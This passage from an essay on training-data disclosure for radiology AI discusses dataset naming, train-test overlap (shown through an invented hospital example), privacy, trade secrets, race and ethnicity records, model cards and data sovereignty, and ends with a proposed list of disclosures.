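Roberts and colleagues could identify the COVID-19 papers that used small children as the comparison group because their authors had named a source for the images, though many gave the wrong name. If those authors had written only "a public dataset", Roberts and colleagues would have had to investigate each model separately.

The best argument for naming datasets is that a team that finds a fault in one can warn the users of every model trained on it. Otherwise, each product's testers would have to find the fault again, and they might miss it, as they can with a model that relies on chest drains. Knowing the datasets also helps a hospital that wants to use one product to check another. If developers trained both on the same labels, the two may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

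A flawed dataset doesn't always pass its flaws to the models trained on it. A team that relabels the CheXpert images, for example, doesn't inherit the errors of the CheXpert labelling program. A dataset's name can therefore identify models that need checking, but it can't prove that they are faulty. Still, the name and version number take only one line to write, so even a modest benefit justifies reporting them.

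### Two models with the same results

An invented example shows how these arguments combine. A hospital in Leicester tests two products, A and B, on 1,000 of its radiographs, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. Each product finds 88 of the 100 cases, including seven of the eight in Black patients, and raises 45 false alarms among the other 900.

Company A trained its model on radiographs from 12 named hospitals in Spain and Portugal. Company B describes its training data only as "large and diverse". When the Leicester hospital asks for details, B reveals that it used a public collection to which the hospital had contributed. That collection includes 400 of the 1,000 test images.

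| Images with a pneumothorax | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 that B trained on | 35 | 39 |
| 60 new to both | 53 | 49 |
| **All 100** | **88** | **88** |

The hospital can now see that B's 88% came partly from images the model had already trained on. On the new images, B's sensitivity is 82% and A's is 88%. The hospital can't conclude that A is better, because the difference is only four patients and could easily be due to chance. It also can't conclude that A is worse for Black patients just because hospitals in Spain and Portugal may have had few of them. For either product, seven out of eight is compatible with a true sensitivity between about 53% and 98%.

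Because of the disclosure, the hospital knows to run another test with radiographs taken after both products came out. With enough of those, the overlap would no longer matter. The hospital should still record which collection product B used, in case someone later finds a fault in it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Testing by group requires each test patient's age, sex or ethnicity, but a description of training data needs only totals. Reporting only totals removes most of the risk to privacy, though some remains when a group is small. If a hospital on a small island reports that one woman over 90 in its training data had a pneumothorax, her neighbors may recognize her. Leaving out that one number doesn't help if the table also gives a total of 40 women and the other age bands add up to 39. The hospital would have to merge two bands or hide a second number. A developer with several sources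 can publish totals across all of them, since three patients from each of 20 hospitals make a group of 60.

Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries, data on a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution, and they recommend reporting only totals in such cases. They also want dataset makers to document how they assessed the risk, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from a careless one. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that rules on consent and data ownership differ between countries. A developer using data from hospitals in several countries may therefore have to publish less about some patients than about others.

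Companies object that training data are trade secrets, an argument recently tested in court, though not for a medical product. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The AI company xAI sued, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that this ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries, according to a legal commentary by Hattingh, so some large developers evidently find a short summary acceptable.

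Companies have more reason to keep the names of partner hospitals secret than patient totals, because a competitor could approach the same hospitals. A company could publish only each hospital's type and region, and tell a buyer in confidence whether the training data included any of the buyer's images. That private answer would not help readers of a published test, so a company that wants to rely on such a test should let the test's authors state whether the test images overlapped with the training data.

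### Race and ethnicity in the records

Where the law limits the recording of race or ethnicity, a developer can't report it. One project that Arora and colleagues reviewed found that, even within the European Union, some countries collect detailed ethnic categories, some accept free text and others offer only a few choices. A developer can still write "not recorded, because national law restricts it", which is more informative than "unknown".

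Yi and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with demographics predicted from the images. According to RSNA, statistical methods can then estimate an upper limit on how unequally a model performs, even if no one's race was recorded. The method is attractive for old datasets, but in a country that restricts the recording of race, predicting it from patients' X-rays may raise the same legal objection as recording it.

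Recorded categories are often wrong, too. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025) collect American evidence of this in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*. At two New York clinics, 33% and 22% of the patients surveyed described their race or ethnicity differently from the clinic's database. One New York health system had no race or ethnicity recorded for 57.9% of its 2.5 million patients. Among patients there who entered their own, 66.5% chose something different from their record. Some of these mismatches may only reflect a longer list of choices, but a training-data table that gives "8.3% Black" from such records is more precise than those records justify.

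Tsalidis and colleagues want medical AI software to carry a short label stating how hospitals collected the race and ethnicity data and what its limitations are, with alternative wording for developers who don't know how it was collected. This seems a sensible requirement for using the categories. A developer who doesn't know whether patients or clerks chose each patient's category should not rely heavily on the percentages in each group.

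Broad categories can also hide differences between the groups within them. Yi and colleagues show that rates of underdiagnosis often differed more between specific groups, such as Korean and Indian patients, than between broad ones, such as Asian and white patients. The warning is fair, but the comparison is biased towards that result because specific groups are smaller and more numerous, so chance alone would produce a wider spread in their rates. It is better to record each patient's specific group, report that group separately if it has enough patients, and otherwise state how it was combined with others.

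According to RSNA, Yi and colleagues propose that every imaging dataset report at least patients' age, sex or gender or both, race, and ethnicity. They also advise keeping race separate from ethnicity, which has become harder in the United States. Since 2024, the federal standard has combined the two in a single question that allows several answers, partly because many people see no difference between them. American datasets that span the change will contain answers in both formats, and their makers will need to say which format each patient's answer used.

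Carey reports in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias* that Yi and colleagues also want datasets to record the view, the hospital, the scanner's brand and model, and whether the patient was an inpatient. The retraining experiments by Alloula and colleagues give stronger support to recording the view than to recording sex or race.

Yi and colleagues' remaining proposals concern the whole field. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* lists a panel to define and update reporting standards, a shared vocabulary for bias and fairness, and standard statistical methods suited to each clinical use. Yi and colleagues also ask researchers and companies to report decision thresholds. A panel could decide which attributes every study must report, which existing guidelines do not specify, but it could not choose one measure of fairness for all purposes. Yi and colleagues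 doubt that such a measure will ever exist.

### The work involved

Arora and colleagues surveyed 20 people with an interest in health data and AI and found support for standards but disagreement about enforcing them. Respondents named time and cost as the greatest barriers. One predicted a "rebellion" if developers had to meet another requirement without compensation, and proposed "soft standards rather than formal checks". A sample of 20 is too small to show how common these views are, but the complaint is reasonable.

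The American government has made a similar argument. Its health IT office, ONC, certifies electronic health record software and requires developers to publish a "model card" for predictive tools in that software. The card covers 31 items, including the composition of the training data, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule meant to reduce costs, would drop the cards entirely. The law firm Reed Smith reports that one reason was the cards' lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the cards to nutrition labels. The change was still a proposal when The Regulatory Review criticized it in August 2026.

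ONC has a point, because nobody seems to have shown that model cards improve patients' care. But model cards can still be useful to the few people who read them closely, who are most likely hospital buyers and researchers rather than doctors in the middle of a shift. The sensible way to reduce the burden is to shorten the list of items to report. Much of the work also needs to be done only once. Alderman and colleagues allow anyone who builds a dataset from existing ones to refer to the original documentation if it is still accurate, and a team that plans ahead can use a program to count patients by age, sex and scanner while collecting the images.

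### Who controls the data

Hospitals in poorer countries may care more about control over their data than about what a distant company discloses. Rana and colleagues, writing from India, argue that richer countries treat the shortage of data from low- and middle-income countries as a gap to fill, when it is also a matter of unequal power. They want data sovereignty, in which the institutions closest to the patients decide how data are collected, who may use them and on what terms, how models built on them are checked, and who shares the benefits. This differs from data localization, which only requires data to stay in a country, and from access, which lets people use data without a say in how the data are governed.

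Rana and colleagues take as their model MIDAS, the Indian program that grades medical datasets. It scores each dataset from 0 to 100 for representativeness, documentation, technical quality and governance, and converts the score to a grade from bronze to diamond. Each dataset undergoes an outside audit before release. Under their wider plan for sharing data between countries, local institutions would keep control of the images and publish descriptions, grades and audit results, and outside evaluators could still test models. Rana and colleagues cite a project in which evaluators audited software for diabetic eye disease through encrypted uploads, without exposing any patient's data.

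This plan fits well with the case for disclosure, which mostly requires descriptions rather than images. The grades are more doubtful. Some of the people Arora and colleagues surveyed objected to rating datasets for diversity, because a dataset that suits one setting may not suit another. A gold-graded Indian collection, for example, could be a poor choice for a hospital in Kenya. There is also little evidence so far that the approach produces better models. Rana and colleagues report that users downloaded the first dataset, 1,000 images of oral lesions, 738 times within a month of its listing on a national platform, but this shows only that people were interested. Some of these researchers also work for the Indian Council of Medical Research, which helps to run MIDAS.

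### Pretraining data that nobody has described

A radiology team that starts from a large pretrained model may be unable to find out what data the model was trained on. The team can still report the model's exact name, version and release date, what its developers have published about the data, and what remains unknown. It can also describe its own training and tuning data in full, and test on images taken after the model's release.

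Laws like California's may provide a little more. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists what developers must describe, including the sources of the data, when they collected it, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information or synthetic data. A summary with this information might show that a chatbot's developer had licensed medical images, but it is unlikely to show whether the images came from Leicester or whether any of the patients were children.

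A team that can run the encoder can measure how strongly it separates images by group, even if the pretraining data is unknown. Alloula and colleagues did this with their two large radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images. The encoders separated images most by type of procedure and view, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. The degree of separation again predicted how much a group's share of the retraining data mattered, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.95. A team could make this measurement before deciding which images to collect. However, it requires images whose groups are known, and it isn't possible with a commercial chatbot that returns only text.

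### What developers should disclose

The arguments above justify a fairly short list:

| Disclosure | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Name and version of each dataset, or the location and type of each hospital, with dates | To check whether a test is external and find models affected by a faulty dataset |
| Whether any test images or patients were in the training, tuning or pretraining data, or that this is unknown | To judge whether the test result can be trusted |
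| Who or what labelled the images, with known errors, and how the team set the threshold | To investigate gaps between groups |
| Main exclusions, X-ray views and scanners | To find shortcuts and types of image that need testing |
| Totals by age band and sex, and by race or ethnicity where lawful, with the number who had the finding and how the hospital recorded the groups | To decide which groups to test first |
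| Name, version and release date of any pretrained model, and what is unknown about its data | To choose test images that the model can't have trained on |

The totals by group have the weakest support of any item on the list, and they belong there mainly because reporting them takes little effort. A developer who lacks some of this information should say so and explain why.

These arguments don't require a company to publish its images or release each patient's ethnicity. They also don't justify rejecting a model just because its pretraining data is undisclosed, if someone has tested it on images it can't have trained on. They don't support quotas either. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* recommends that funders set minimum thresholds for representativeness before they pay for a study. But no experiment so far has identified a share of women or Black patients above which a model becomes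 safe for them, and some people surveyed by Arora and colleagues feared that strict diversity rules could take products away from patients who already have few. A funder might still want a threshold because it considers it unfair for publicly funded research to leave people out, a separate argument that would hold even if the models worked equally well for everyone.
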